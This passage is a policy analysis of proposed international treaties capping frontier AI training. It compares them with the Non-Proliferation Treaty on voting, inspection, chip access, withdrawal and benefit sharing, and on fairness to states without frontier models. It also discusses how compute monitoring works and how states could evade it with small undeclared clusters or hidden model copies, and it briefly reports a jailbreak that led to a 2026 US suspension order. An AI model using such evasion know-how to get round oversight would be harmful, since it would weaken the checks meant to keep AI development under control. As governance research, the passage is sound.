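Even under a common ceiling, Norland could keep building better models without using more FLOP. The institute's draft cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year as methods improve.

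### How an equal cap can favour the leader

The cap restricts new training most for Norland, which has to cut the computation in its training runs by 99.8 per cent. Yet the treaty might leave Norland further ahead of the others than it would have been otherwise. AI models normally lose their lead quickly as competitors train larger ones. Under the cap, nobody could train a new model with more than 1/500 of the computation used for Norland's existing one, so rivals could not overtake Norland by training a larger model.

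How long this advantage lasts depends on how fast training methods improve. At the estimated rate, a new run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match Norland's old model in five to six years and Estria's in little more than one. But the institute's draft also restricts research into more efficient training, because otherwise people could build dangerous models below the cap. If those restrictions worked perfectly, Norland's lead would last as long as the treaty. Better enforcement would therefore prolong the privilege, while also making everyone safer if the drafters are right about the danger.

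If a ban on producing bomb material left existing stocks alone, it would likewise burden the states that wanted to produce more and favour those that already had plenty.

This privilege is weaker than the nuclear one in some respects. Sudia can download and run published models, but states without nuclear weapons have no comparable way to get warheads. Norland also gives something up, because its companies may have spent heavily on data centres for training that the treaty forbids. If the drafters are right that larger models could kill everyone, all three states gain far more from the cap than any of them loses. The non-nuclear states gained similarly from each other's promises under the NPT, but many of them still resented the five states allowed to keep nuclear weapons.

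The cut-off date is also a problem. The institute's draft treats a model as existing if its developer created it before the agreement entered into force. Governments would probably negotiate for months or years, during which every developer would have a reason to finish the largest training run it could. An AI treaty could avoid this by using a past date, as the NPT did, but then owners would have to give up any large model they had trained since that date.

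Delay would also make the privilege more valuable. In August 2025, the drafters judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to do much to speed up the creation of superintelligence. If the treaty entered into force later, the leaders could keep whatever they had built by then.

### Voting

The clearest privileges in the institute's draft are decision-making powers. An executive council, whose only initial members are the United States and China, sets policy, adopts the budget and appoints the head of the technical body. The council acts by consensus, and either member can veto the technical body's decisions, including changes to the thresholds. In return, only council members pay for the coalition's regular budget.

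Voting is more unequal under the institute's draft than under the NPT. Amendments take effect as soon as the council agrees on them. Other parties may suggest changes and attend a review conference every three years, but they have no vote. The United States and China could therefore change Brazil's duties without its consent, whereas Brazil can avoid a new duty under the NPT by refusing to ratify the amendment.

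The drafters compare the council to the Board of Governors that oversees nuclear inspections. The comparison is weak because states without nuclear weapons also sit on that board. Their better arguments are that no agreement would work without the United States and China, and that a small council can respond quickly when AI methods change. They add that the council could expand and that governments would negotiate its membership.

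Speed is a good reason to let a small body adjust thresholds. In an emergency, the draft lets the head of the technical body change them immediately for thirty days. Because that power already covers urgent cases, speed is a much weaker reason to let two governments rewrite the treaty itself.

Miotti's draft has no council of leading states. All parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds, and would negotiate in good faith to create an agency that could adjust them. The draft borrows more of the NPT's language than of its structure. Its Article IX commits every party to "pursue in good faith negotiations on effective measures" to end and prevent an AI arms race. This repeats much of the wording of Article VI of the NPT and, like Article VI, sets no deadline. But the draft's ban would already bind the leading states, so other states would not depend on this promise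 as the non-nuclear states depend on Article VI.

Under the conditional treaty, safety institutes would set the threshold. Scholefield and colleagues listed institutes in Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada in early 2025. China had no official institute, though five Chinese bodies together did similar work. Most countries would therefore have no institute in the network that sets the threshold. The paper reports a suggestion for regional institutes to support these countries, which could give them some influence if the regional institutes also helped set the threshold.

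### Inspection

Under the institute's draft, a Brazilian laboratory that wants to train a model with 10²³ FLOP must show the coalition its code and data, and wait for on-site inspectors from the United States and China to approve the run in writing. Either country's inspectors can refuse. The same rule applies to an American laboratory, so a Chinese inspector could stop an American training run. The five nuclear-weapon states never accepted anything like this under the NPT. The United States and China inspect each other, but Brazil has no right to send inspectors to either.

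The leaders can also limit scrutiny of themselves. A party that suspects a secret project can ask for a challenge inspection (a visit to a suspected site at short notice), but the council must approve it unanimously. A council member such as China could therefore block an inspection of its own site, but a state outside the council, such as Brazil, could not. The council must also be unanimous when it decides whether a party has broken the agreement.

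Parties may also get special procedures that give foreign inspectors less access to sensitive facilities. This exception is open to every party, but states with large military or intelligence data centres would use it most. The drafters acknowledge that such differences could damage the agreement if other states thought them unfair.

The conditional treaty would require audits of anyone who trains a model above the threshold, including armed forces, which the NPT's compulsory inspections do not cover. But the most thorough tests need access to a model's inner workings, and Scholefield and colleagues report that institutes may be able to run these only on models developed in their own jurisdiction. In that case, other countries would have to accept the results. An American institute, for example, would decide whether an American model was safe, and a government that distrusted Washington would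 have little reason to trust its finding.

The paper suggests that an international institution might inspect data centres to reduce suspicion. Inspections would help show where training takes place, but not whether the resulting model is dangerous. The paper also gives no exemption to an international research laboratory, which does more for equality than inspections would. Some earlier proposals reserved the largest permitted models for such a laboratory, and its host and main funders might have gained most from it.

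### Chips and the right to qualify

Access to chips is the main incentive to join two of these agreements. Under the institute's draft, parties can normally buy AI chips from each other, while sales to non-parties face a presumption of denial. Chipmaking machines are harder to get, since even a sale between two parties needs the consent of both the United States and China. The drafters fear that a state could otherwise join, build a chip industry and then withdraw. States that already make chips may keep their factories if they accept monitoring, so the draft grandfathers existing factories as well as existing models.

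Belfield would make access to chips depend on conduct. In his Secure Chips Agreement, an international agency would help to write safeguards for frontier AI and check whether countries follow them. Only countries that comply could import large quantities of the most advanced chips, though a country that falls short could correct its practices and ask the members to reassess it. A country could not simply stockpile chips and then ignore the rules, because newer chips make older ones uncompetitive within a few years. The scheme needs the cooperation of only a few suppliers, because the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the critical steps in production.

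The right to qualify is a major difference between Belfield's proposal and the NPT. India, which the NPT permanently excludes from its privileged group, could earn the same access to chips as Britain under the proposal. Belfield models his proposal on the NPT's export rules, not its cut-off date.

Belfield nevertheless concedes that critics may call the agreement arrogant and say that, like the NPT, it creates an "unfair divide" between states that may have a dangerous capability and states that may not. He expects that large chip importers without effective AI regulation, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, could resent the limits. China might see the agreement as another hostile act. Belfield thinks this would not be entirely fair, because the United States and its allies already restrict chip exports and his agreement would at least offer a way to have those restrictions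 loosened.

Conditional access is better for buyers than a complete ban on sales but more restrictive than an open market, so the strength of that answer depends on the baseline. The answer is also weaker for China than it first appears. Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies without China, so China would have to satisfy rules written and interpreted by its rivals.

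The penalty for breaking the rules, a cutoff of chip supplies, is also unequal. It would hurt Saudi Arabia, which imports chips, but would be much harder to use against the United States, because the other suppliers are all its allies. The safeguards could bind American developers as strictly as Saudi ones on paper, but only the Saudi government would have to fear losing its supply.

The right to qualify may also have limited value for most countries. Belfield estimates that by 2030 the largest training run could need hundreds of billions of dollars in investment and five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses. Few countries could afford that even with full access to chips, although many would want chips to run models that others had trained. He separately proposes that the United States and its allies carry out frontier training in a joint project. If governments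 adopted both ideas, a compliant country outside the alliance could buy chips, but the alliance might still control frontier training.

### Staying out and leaving

Miotti's draft treaty treats all states alike on entry and exit. It would take effect 60 days after the second ratification, so any two countries could bring it into force. A party could withdraw over extraordinary events, as under the NPT, but would have to wait six months instead of three. No article denies chips to states that don't join, so a leading state would lose little by staying out.

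Staying outside the institute's draft treaty would be far riskier. Besides losing access to chips, a non-party could face "Protective Actions" if there were credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. These range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware, though sanctions and diplomacy would normally come first. A state that left the coalition would still be subject to the ban in practice, whereas leaving the NPT at least frees a state from its legal promise not to build a bomb.

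Every party has the same right to take these actions. Sudia could lawfully bomb a data centre in Norland if Norland were breaking the rules and milder measures had failed, but Sudia probably lacks the means. The council reviews each action afterwards and can punish a party whose attack was unnecessary or disproportionate. The council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

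## How would states without frontier AI judge such a treaty?

No treaty on advanced AI exists, so the closest evidence of how states would judge one is how governments have reacted to the existing inequality it would start from. The United States already decides which countries may buy the best chips, and it once decided who could use the best models. It does this under its own law, without needing other countries' consent.

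### Three tiers of chip buyers

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department published a rule that sorted chip buyers into three groups. Eighteen partners of the United States, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy advanced AI chips almost freely. About two dozen states under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could not buy them. Every other country could buy roughly 50,000 chips through 2027, a limit its government could double by reaching an agreement with Washington. India, Israel, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates were in this middle group.

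In May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule, two days before most of it was due to take effect. The Commerce Department objected mainly to the burden on American companies, but it also said the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. American officials had similar worries about "second class status" while negotiating the NPT.

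Because the caps never took effect, any resentment they caused came from the ranking itself. Some of that resentment has outlasted the rule. *Kicking down the AI ladder*, written for The New Indian Express more than a year after the rule was withdrawn, describes the caps as something India still faces. That is out of date, although the United States still restricts sales of its best chips to China.

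### The suspension of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the American government ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied to foreigners "whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's foreign staff, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). To be sure of complying, the company disabled both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

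The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. It replied that the flaws the jailbreak exposed were minor and that other public models could find them too, though it had an obvious interest in saying so. While the controls were in force, the Commerce Department approved selected organisations to use Mythos again. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began to restore access the next day, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026).

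The order's wording favoured Americans, but it affected them and foreigners almost equally, since a bank in Ohio lost the models on the same evening as a bank in Mumbai. Americans had more influence over the decision, however. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter asking Washington to lift the order, while foreign governments could only ask through diplomats. *US govt's curbs on Anthropic models reignite calls for sovereign AI* (Das and Aryan, 2026) reports that a senior Indian official said his government would do so. India had joined Anthropic's cyber-defence programme only weeks before.

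Other governments concluded that they depended too much on American models. A European Commission spokesman said the case underlined Europe's need for technological sovereignty, according to 24 Chasa's *"Политико": Ограниченията на САЩ за Anthropic оголиха зависимостта на ЕС от AI* ("Politico: US restrictions on Anthropic exposed the EU's dependence on AI"). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, warned against relying on a few powerful AI tools, Vestnik Kavkaza reported. In the House of Lords, a minister said Britain should build technologies that others cannot do without, according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*.

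These governments were objecting to their dependence on the United States, not arguing that dangerous models should stay on the market. A treaty that obliged Washington to give notice and reasons before cutting off foreign users would give them more protection than they had in June. A treaty that let two governments withdraw a model without giving anyone else a hearing would turn a temporary order into a permanent arrangement.

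### A declaration by ten states

In November 2026 the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity with Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The signatories agreed to protect AI supply chains and to cooperate against the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology, according to VOA (2026). The nine partners all take part in Pax Silica, an American-led programme on technology supply chains that began in December 2025.

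China's foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, objected, saying that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed dividing countries by ideology or forming closed, exclusive groupings. The State Department had said at the launch of Pax Silica that the programme was not meant to isolate any one country. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed its own AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones, at a conference in Shanghai in July.

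Five of the nine partners (India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates) had been in the middle tier of the 2025 chip rule. Washington's ranking of states can therefore change within two years, whereas the NPT's list of nuclear-weapon states has been closed since 1967. This gives a state outside the inner group a reason to negotiate its way in rather than attack the ranking. India can offer a large market and many engineers, and Qatar can offer money. Kiribati has very little that Washington needs, so such an informal club could leave the poorest states worse off than a treaty that any state may join.

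### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Treaty drafts that give the United States and China joint control assume that both governments would want to limit AI development. Their talks in the autumn of 2026 offer little support for that assumption.

The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, held a first round of AI talks in New York on 20 September. President Xi Jinping then visited Washington, and both governments published lists of what they had agreed. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House's list, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) gives the Chinese one. The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November.

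| Subject | Where it is recorded | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI | Both governments' written lists | Next round due that month |
| Channel for reporting AI incidents to each other | Both governments' written lists | Not yet working in the week of the Shenzhen summit |
| Human involvement in military decisions made with AI | Bessent's remarks to the broadcaster CNBC | In no written statement |
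| Limit on AI development | Nowhere | President Trump rejects one |

The White House's list says the leaders agreed to call the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while China's list refers to artificial intelligence. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that nobody has explained which incidents would be serious enough for the channel.

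The promise about military decisions is even weaker. VOA reports that Bessent described it after the Shenzhen meeting, but only one side has described it, and only aloud, so other states have nothing to cite later. In 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither government's list from September 2026 repeated even that.

Trump told reporters that the United States led China by at least a year and so was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. China also has little enthusiasm for a slowdown. The Indian Express' *In great powers' AI race, New Delhi's place will depend on capabilities* reports that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a "Cold War script". On this reading, the United States would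 first widen its lead by restricting China and then offer a mutual slowdown.

China's suspicion matters for the treaty's legitimacy because China has frontier AI but trails the United States. A cap that left existing models in use would give China an advantage over India but leave it at a disadvantage to the United States. The treaty could therefore privilege China, and China could still complain that the terms were unequal.

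### What other governments asked for

While Washington and Beijing prepared for their summit, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched an appeal at the UN on 21 September. Its first 22 signatories represented 20 countries and the European Commission. They included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three requests:

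1. Companies should accept mandatory testing before they release a model, with independent evaluators.
2. Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that all regions have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

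The leaders also wanted stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". They asked for expertise in every region. If governments carried out that request, it would answer the objection that the conditional treaty relies on safety institutes that mostly rich countries have. An institution that convened all states would differ even more from a council of two.

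The world leaders' appeal for oversight of frontier AI is not binding. It creates no agency and sets no thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), and The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* notes that it does not expressly ask for a slowdown. Signing such a text commits leaders to little, so their signatures don't show whether they would accept a cap on their own companies. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that safeguards need international cooperation because the risks cross borders, a reason that would support almost any treaty.

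The appeal does suggest that states can dislike the NPT's inequality and still want AI under control. Ireland and South Africa, which have pressed the nuclear-weapon states to disarm for decades, both signed it. The five nuclear-weapon states, India and Japan were not among the first signatories, but they do not necessarily oppose controls. President Macron of France called for stronger controls in the same week, according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), a response by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked for "responsible pacing", while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

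Support for limits led by the two powers alone is harder to find among governments. The economics writer Martin Wolf has called for an AI disarmament treaty between the United States and China, according to The New Indian Express. Other states might well welcome such a treaty, because it would restrain the two states that could do the most harm and they would benefit without signing anything. They would object more strongly if the two powers also claimed the right to set limits for everyone else, as the two would under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft.

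### The comparison with the NPT

The New Indian Express makes the most direct comparison with the NPT. It argues that the loudest calls for restraint come from people who accepted none while building AI and still stand to gain from it. It repeats old complaints about the NPT, including the unfulfilled promise in Article VI and Jaswant Singh's charge of nuclear apartheid. Amodei had proposed compulsory testing by bodies that the American government would authorise. The newspaper replies that this would let Washington influence which AI systems anyone could deploy, and cites the June suspension as an example of a de facto veto.

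The newspaper concludes that India earned its place in nuclear trade by building capability first and receiving an exemption in 2008, and that it should now make itself indispensable to some part of the AI supply chain. It does not conclude that India should refuse global rules. If many governments reason this way, an unequal treaty would lead them to build more capability and bargain harder, though they might still join. Even if they joined, the treaty would have given them a reason to develop the dangerous AI it was meant to limit.

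Two other Indian writers criticise great-power control for different reasons. In *Ahimsa against extinction* (Kumar, 2026), Ajay Kumar takes the danger of human extinction seriously but also sees danger in the concentration of AI in two countries. He does not want the rest of the world to be a mere "decision-taker". An analyst at the Takshashila Institution, an Indian research centre, rejects the nuclear comparison altogether in The Indian Express' *On AI, the US and China have an outdated arms race mindset*. The analyst argues that fissile material is rare and controllable, whereas models are easy to copy, and that India should favour open models because no single government can switch them off.

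The point about copying is right for models that developers have already published. It is weaker for the next generation, because training a frontier model takes a very large cluster of chips, which inspectors can find more easily than a file. The argument for open models also assumes that developers will keep releasing them, which a treaty cap might prevent.

India's government has been more guarded than its newspapers. Prime Minister Narendra Modi said at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that AI, like nuclear power, could destroy or do good, according to The Business Times' *At an AI summit, India tries to find a way*. His comparison did not extend to treaties. Business Today's *India At UN* reported that in July a junior foreign minister, Kirti Vardhan Singh, told a UN meeting in Geneva that poorer countries cannot take a meaningful part in AI governance until gaps in capacity close.

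News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reports that an Indian delegate told the UN in October that nuclear disarmament needs a universal and non-discriminatory framework. A month later India signed the San Francisco Declaration, which only ten states had joined, even though the standard it set for disarmament would naturally apply to AI too. This suggests that India objects less to exclusive groups when it is a member.

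### Pooled development as a hedge

States that distrust both the market and a future treaty can try to build frontier models together. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of mid-sized economies modelled on Airbus or CERN, the European physics laboratory. By its estimate, the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. States without frontier models can rent American or Chinese systems, but the supplier can then copy their data or cut them off. If they do without, they fall behind economically and militarily.

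The case for pooling is that training a model costs the same whether it serves one country or twenty, although the cost of running it grows with the number of users. The blueprint projects that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the leading cluster of chips will cost $20.6 billion. If ten countries shared that cluster equally, each would pay about $2 billion.

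The plan would give its members a hedge against a cut-off like the one that came seven months later. Abecassis and colleagues also expect that having their own models would give these states "valuable cards" in future negotiations over AI.

The blueprint is too optimistic in places. It reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, but that figure includes people who left long ago for American companies and may not want to return. The European Union's commitments to AI computing, which the blueprint puts at over €20 billion, would buy roughly one leading cluster at the price projected for 2028. The partners would also have to agree on where to put it and who could use it first.

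A training cap could defeat the plan if it came too early. If a treaty banned new runs above 10²⁴ FLOP while the partnership was still building its cluster, American and Chinese companies would keep their large models, and the partners would have an expensive cluster that they could not fully use. Governments that had paid for it would have good reason to delay the treaty or demand an exception.

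### Grievance and conjecture

There are already complaints about unequal treatment and efforts to depend less on the United States. Neither is yet a loss of legitimacy in the sense used for the NPT and the climate treaties, because there is no common rule to refuse. The efforts also have other causes, since European politicians wanted their own AI companies for jobs and growth before June 2026, and researchers published the blueprint before the suspension.

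States without frontier AI have interests too different for a single prediction, so the claim that they would reject a treaty led by two powers is conjecture. Kenya has no prospect of training a frontier model soon, so a cap would barely restrict it now and might protect it from other countries' accidents. France has Mistral, the strongest European AI company, and would give up a real chance of catching up. If the treaty let the leaders keep using their existing models, France would probably object more than Kenya, although Kenya is much further behind.

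Some of the states most likely to object have more power than the non-nuclear states had in 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union could build bombs without anyone's help, but American AI companies depend on chip suppliers such as Taiwan and the Netherlands. A treaty that restricts where chips go would need those suppliers to enforce it. Even without training their own models, they could refuse to enforce it if they thought its terms were unfair.

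## What could frontier states owe in return, and could it be enforced?

The states that gave up nuclear weapons under the NPT received, in Article VI, an unenforceable promise of disarmament talks. An AI treaty that stopped most states from building a frontier model would need to offer them something better in return. The states that lead in AI could stop frontier training at the same time as everyone else, delete or publish their existing models, share access to AI and income from it, or let other states help decide when the limits end.

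| Return | Who performs first | How others can check | What happens on default | Can the leaders undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping frontier training | Everyone at once | Inspectors monitor chips | Sanctions, loss of hardware or attack | Yes, by restarting |
| Deleting existing models | The owners | Badly, since a copy may survive | Others may never find out | Yes, from a hidden copy |
| Publishing existing models | The owners | By downloading them | Others go without | No |
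| Sharing access and income | The leaders, in instalments | By using the service and counting the money | Others can withhold something in turn | Access, but not money already paid |
| Giving up control over the end | The leaders, on signing | By reading the voting rules | The leaders ignore a vote | Yes, by leaving |

### Models, chips and warheads

Inspectors can weigh and seal the plutonium or uranium left after a state dismantles a warhead, but deleting an AI model leaves no such material, and the state may have kept a copy.

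Chips are easier to control than plutonium because, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty notes, they typically last only a few years, while plutonium lasts for decades. A leading state therefore has to keep buying or making more. Belfield notes that each item on the nuclear exporters' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. A country that controls one of those steps could hurt a leading state by refusing to sell, though the damage would take a few years to build up.

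### What three years do to a fixed threshold

Better training methods weaken any fixed compute threshold. The institute's draft assumes that training efficiency triples each year, which would be a 27-fold gain over three years. A run at the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would then produce a model as capable as one that takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. To keep the maximum capability where it is now, the parties would have to lower the limit to about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP.

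Cheating would also become easier. By the drafters' figures, 16 H100s, the largest cluster anyone may keep undeclared, would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. After three years of progress at this rate, the same cluster could train an equally capable model in about 27 days.

The compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls over time, but estimates of the rate vary widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models in which this compute halved every 8.4 months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a factor of two to six a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared newer models with older ones that they matched using less compute and found a median factor of about ten a year, but it describes this method as quite unreliable.

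| Estimate | Factor per year | Factor over three years |
|---|---|---|
| The institute's draft | 3 | 27 |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 2.7 | About 20 (range 6 to 256) |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 to 6 | 8 to 216 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | About 10 | About 1,000 |

A treaty might slow this progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that better methods help large training runs far more than small ones. Over ten years the gain may have been only 20-fold for runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, compared with a common estimate of 22,000-fold overall. If a cap stopped runs from growing, methods might improve by less than a factor of three a year. But runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP are a hundred million times smaller than the cap, so the finding does not show how much less. Progress also comes in jumps. The institute's drafters cite an estimate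 that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, delivered about two years of improvement at once.

Whoever sets the training limit also decides how long the leading states stay ahead, and states without frontier models have mixed interests in that decision. If the limit stays at 10²⁴ FLOP, they can catch up with the leaders' old models, but so can anyone who wants to build a dangerous model. If the parties lower the limit to keep capability steady, a state that joined expecting to train up to 10²⁴ FLOP loses 96 per cent of its allowance in three years and still cannot match the leaders' old models.

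### Stopping at the same time

Under the institute's draft, every party would stop new training above the limit when the agreement enters into force, so no state would have to trust another to act later. Inspectors would then monitor the chips, and could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun declared jobs to check the results. Training with 2025 methods needs much faster links between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could also require slow cables. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

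These checks work better for training than for use. The drafters concede that it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than that an existing model is not doing forbidden research. They expect the second task to become harder as models improve.

A party that suspects a breach can demand an explanation, which the accused state must give within five days. The council can then make the offender hand over AI hardware, unless the United States or China vetoes the ruling. The drafters mention switches that would let each of these two countries permanently shut off the other's data centres without a vote, but leave them out of the text because they prefer minimal deterrence. They also accept an estimate that secure controls built into chips could take another two to five years to develop. Switches held only by the United States and China would not help Brazil if the two countries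 resumed training together.

A leading state could restart quickly because it would keep its chips. The drafters estimate that if governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to let states keep the chips so that people could continue using existing AI.

Such restraint has little precedent. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Frontier models, unlike CFCs, have no ready substitute.

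Stopping together would also repay other states only in part, because the leaders would keep their existing models.

### Deleting or publishing existing models

Deletion would remove that advantage if other states could be sure of it. But an inspector who watches an engineer erase the files in one data centre can't tell whether a drive elsewhere holds a copy. Monitoring of chips would stop the owner from selling a hidden model to millions of customers, since that takes large clusters, but not from using it secretly on a small scale. The 16 H100s that anyone may keep undeclared have 1,280 gigabytes of memory together, enough to hold a model with a trillion weights at one byte each. An intelligence agency could therefore run such a model on chips it never had to declare.

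Publishing the weights is easier to verify, because any government can download them, but only inspectors who had seen the training records would know whether a company had released its best model. Publication is also permanent, which would appeal to governments that remember how Washington cut off foreign users in June 2026. But nobody can recall a published model if someone later finds a dangerous use for it.

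A treaty could reduce that danger by delaying publication until other developers could build an equally good model under the cap. If the compute needed to train such a model falls by a factor of three a year, a 10²⁴ FLOP run could match a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP after about two years. Publishing the original model then would add little danger, but it would also be worth less to the states receiving it. Kenya would save the cost of training a similar model but would still have to find the chips to run it.

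### Sharing access and income

Researchers call the third return "benefit sharing". *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, from the research centre GovAI, defines it as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic and wider benefits. Its advocates want, among other things, inclusive growth and more technological self-determination for poorer countries. A summary by Clare, Manning and Dennis distinguishes between sharing resources, sharing access and sharing profits.

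Benefits can also persuade states to join a treaty. The case studies in *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) show that security agreements often offer them for this purpose. Scholefield and colleagues report a suggestion that leading states might also favor offering benefits, because doing so could increase their share of the world market. A leading state with that motive would rather give other states access to its own models, which makes them customers, than share chips that could help them compete.

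The forms of sharing differ most in how easily a frontier state can take them back. It can end access to its AI systems within hours. A state that has received chips keeps them, but needs replacements within a few years. Frontier states cannot take back money they have already paid into a fund they do not control. A poor state that distrusts them should therefore prefer money in advance, although money is what rich states have been slowest to provide under the climate treaties.

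A charge per chip would be easier to verify than one based on profits, because inspectors would already be counting chips. Profits would also be a poor basis for the payments because companies can move them between countries. A levy of $500 a year on each of ten million declared chips, for instance, would raise $5 billion a year.

Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) warn in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that rivalry between the United States and China strongly influences who receives AI's benefits. If each country chose its own recipients, both would probably favour their friends. A common fund with published rules would make that harder, so the two countries may like it less.

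If a leading state stopped paying into the fund, other states could close their markets to its AI products. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal for an organisation that would certify whether states meet international standards. Certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. If the standards included paying into the fund, a leading state that stopped paying would lose its certification and, as a result, foreign customers. This would work only if most large buyers took part, since Kenya alone buys too little to have an effect.

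### Control over when the limits end

The institute's draft has no end date. The institute suggests that the parties might lift the limits once researchers have spent years successfully solving alignment problems (making AI systems do what people intend) and agree that their methods work. The parties might also require strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored AI project. The institute leaves the details open. Only the United States and China can amend the draft, so they would decide whether the world had met these conditions.

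Older treaties offer no model for such a test. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Lennart Finke, 2026) surveyed eight agreements: the NPT, the nuclear ban treaty, the first START treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Washington Naval Treaty, the Paris Agreement and the two ozone treaties, counted as one. It found that none sets specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. Some have a fixed term, such as START's fifteen years, but the agreements mostly deal with a single state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

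Finke grades several conditions that could allow a higher limit. A fixed term is easy to verify, but its end doesn't indicate whether AI has become safer, and developers who expect it to expire can use the time to prepare. A period without AI accidents would be weak evidence of safety, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident on purpose. If the condition were a joint global project that required a particular state's participation, that state could prolong the limits by refusing to join. Progress in safety research and in society's readiness scores best for accuracy, but there is no agreed way to measure it.

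Finke therefore recommends that the agreement run for five years while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing its limits. These conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social change, and the parties would have to accept them. If the parties could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Finke borrows the idea from the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose parties agreed to do research in 1985 and added binding limits two years later. In his version the limits apply from the start, because AI develops much faster than ozone damage did.

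This would give other parties more say than a council of two. But the agreement ends unless the parties agree to extend it, which favours the leading states. A leading state could reject every proposed condition, wait for the fifth year and restart training before anyone else, since it would have the largest clusters. In 1995, by contrast, a majority could extend the NPT even if some nuclear-weapon states objected. Finke also considers letting a subset of the parties approve the conditions. If that subset were the leading states, they would have the same control as in the institute's draft.

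His withdrawal rule favours the leaders more openly. A party could leave over extraordinary events by giving four months' notice. He imagines a country outside the agreement that was far behind but now has enough chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a signatory that gave notice when building began could resume larger runs in time to "stay ahead". The notice period protects a lead over outsiders, but it also lets a leading signatory escape its duties quickly. Signatories with no frontier AI would have four months to prepare for a new race.

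The institute's draft requires a departing state to give twelve months' notice and to remove or disable its large chip clusters under supervision. That would protect the remaining parties much better, but only if the United States and China could be made to comply. Finke would drop the right to withdraw if no one outside the treaty had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

### One possible bargain

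An agreement could combine the four returns and pair each step the leading states take with a duty for the other members. In the sketch below, a state counts as leading in any year when it holds at least a tenth of the members' AI computing power, so the group can change without an amendment, unlike the NPT's five states or the climate convention's lists. The dates are illustrative.

| Date | Leading states | Other members | If the leading states default |
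|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Stop new training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Stop too | The limit lapses for everyone, unless the offender stops within 60 days |
| Month 2 | Declare large clusters and admit inspectors from all regions | Do the same by month 4 | Other members may delay their own inspections |
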